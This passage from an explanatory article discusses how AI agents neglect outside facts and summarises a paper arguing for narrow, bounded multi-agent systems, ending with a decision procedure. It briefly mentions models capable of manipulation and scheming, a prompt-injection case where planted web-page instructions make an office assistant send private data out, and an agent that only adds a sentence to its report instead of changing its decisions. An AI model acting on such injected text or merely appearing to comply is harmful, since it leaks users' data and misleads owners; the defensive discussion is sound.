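An agent that ignores household income may have the right objective but have trained only on years without a slump. Its owner could retrain it on records that include slumps, or give it an explicit rule, such as reviewing next month's order whenever incomes fall by more than 3%. Either way, the owner should check that the agent's decisions change, because an agent given a new instruction may only add a sentence to its report.

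### Keeping agents narrow on purpose

Most of these remedies give an agent more information, more tasks or more freedom. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, argue that developers should often do the opposite. They propose building systems from agents with deliberately limited abilities, information, tools and budgets, so that the system can do broad work even though no single agent can.

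Their main argument concerns safety. A highly capable general model may also be good at manipulation and scheming, and developers may struggle to remove these abilities without weakening the useful ones. A narrow agent may be less able to do harm. Developers can test it against a short description of what it may read, do and produce, and can monitor the messages between agents. For example, Hyland and colleagues say that an office assistant should not be able to read private data, read untrusted web pages and communicate externally without restriction all at once. An attacker could plant instructions on a web page that make such an assistant send the data out.

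The paper accepts that narrow agents provide less general ability for the same computation, but considers the loss well worth accepting. Its case rests largely on analogies with firms, markets and living organisms, which don't establish how much safety a given limit provides. It also discusses several objections. Useful and dangerous abilities may be hard to separate, and a team of narrow agents can behave in unexpected ways. The coordinating agent may need so much information and authority that it brings back the original danger. Specialists can also fail when conditions change.

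The last objection is the most relevant to neglect. Hyland and colleagues suggest training agents to recognise the limits of their competence and pass harder cases to more general agents or to people. But a kettle agent that has never received income figures may not realise that a slump is outside its competence. A warning based on its own forecasts would be more reliable. If sales fall outside its predicted range two weeks in a row, the software could stop it from changing prices and alert the owner. Nobody would need to know which outside fact was responsible, but the check fails if the agent's ranges are too wide or if two outside changes have opposite effects on sales that cancel out.

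The owner can also limit what an agent does more strictly than what it reads. A kettle agent that reads public economic statistics but can change the price by no more than 5% gains useful information and very little power to cause harm. Hyland and colleagues likewise recommend separating knowledge from authority and proposals from approval. Private customer records are different, because access to them is itself a risk. The case for restricting permissions and sensitive data is therefore stronger than the case for restricting public facts about the economy.

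When a limit on information does serve a safety purpose, the owner has to compare the harm it prevents with the harm from missed facts. If a slump comes once in ten years and the narrow agent loses $2,000 by missing it, the limit costs about $200 a year. That would be worth paying to prevent a serious leak of customer data, but not to save a few cents in tokens.

### A decision procedure

1. Estimate what the neglect costs. If it costs less than any remedy would, leave the agent alone.
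2. Check the log for the outside fact. If it never reached the agent, connect the source, unless there is a good safety reason not to. If the fact did reach the agent but compaction removed it, keep it in protected text or notes.
3. In a team, give every agent all the facts and run the case again. If the team now decides correctly, use shared state or a single agent.
4. Ask the agent directly about the fact. If it answers wrongly although the fact is in its context window, shorten the window or retrieve the fact separately.
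5. Change the fact and see whether the decision changes as it should. If it doesn't, correct the objective, the training or the rule that the agent follows.
6. If the decision is right but the report omits the fact, widen the instruction. Add a reviewer if a missed fact would be serious enough to justify the false alerts.
7. Test the changed agent on new cases, with and without an important outside fact, and count the misses, false alerts and tokens. Keep the remedy only if it prevents more harm than it costs.
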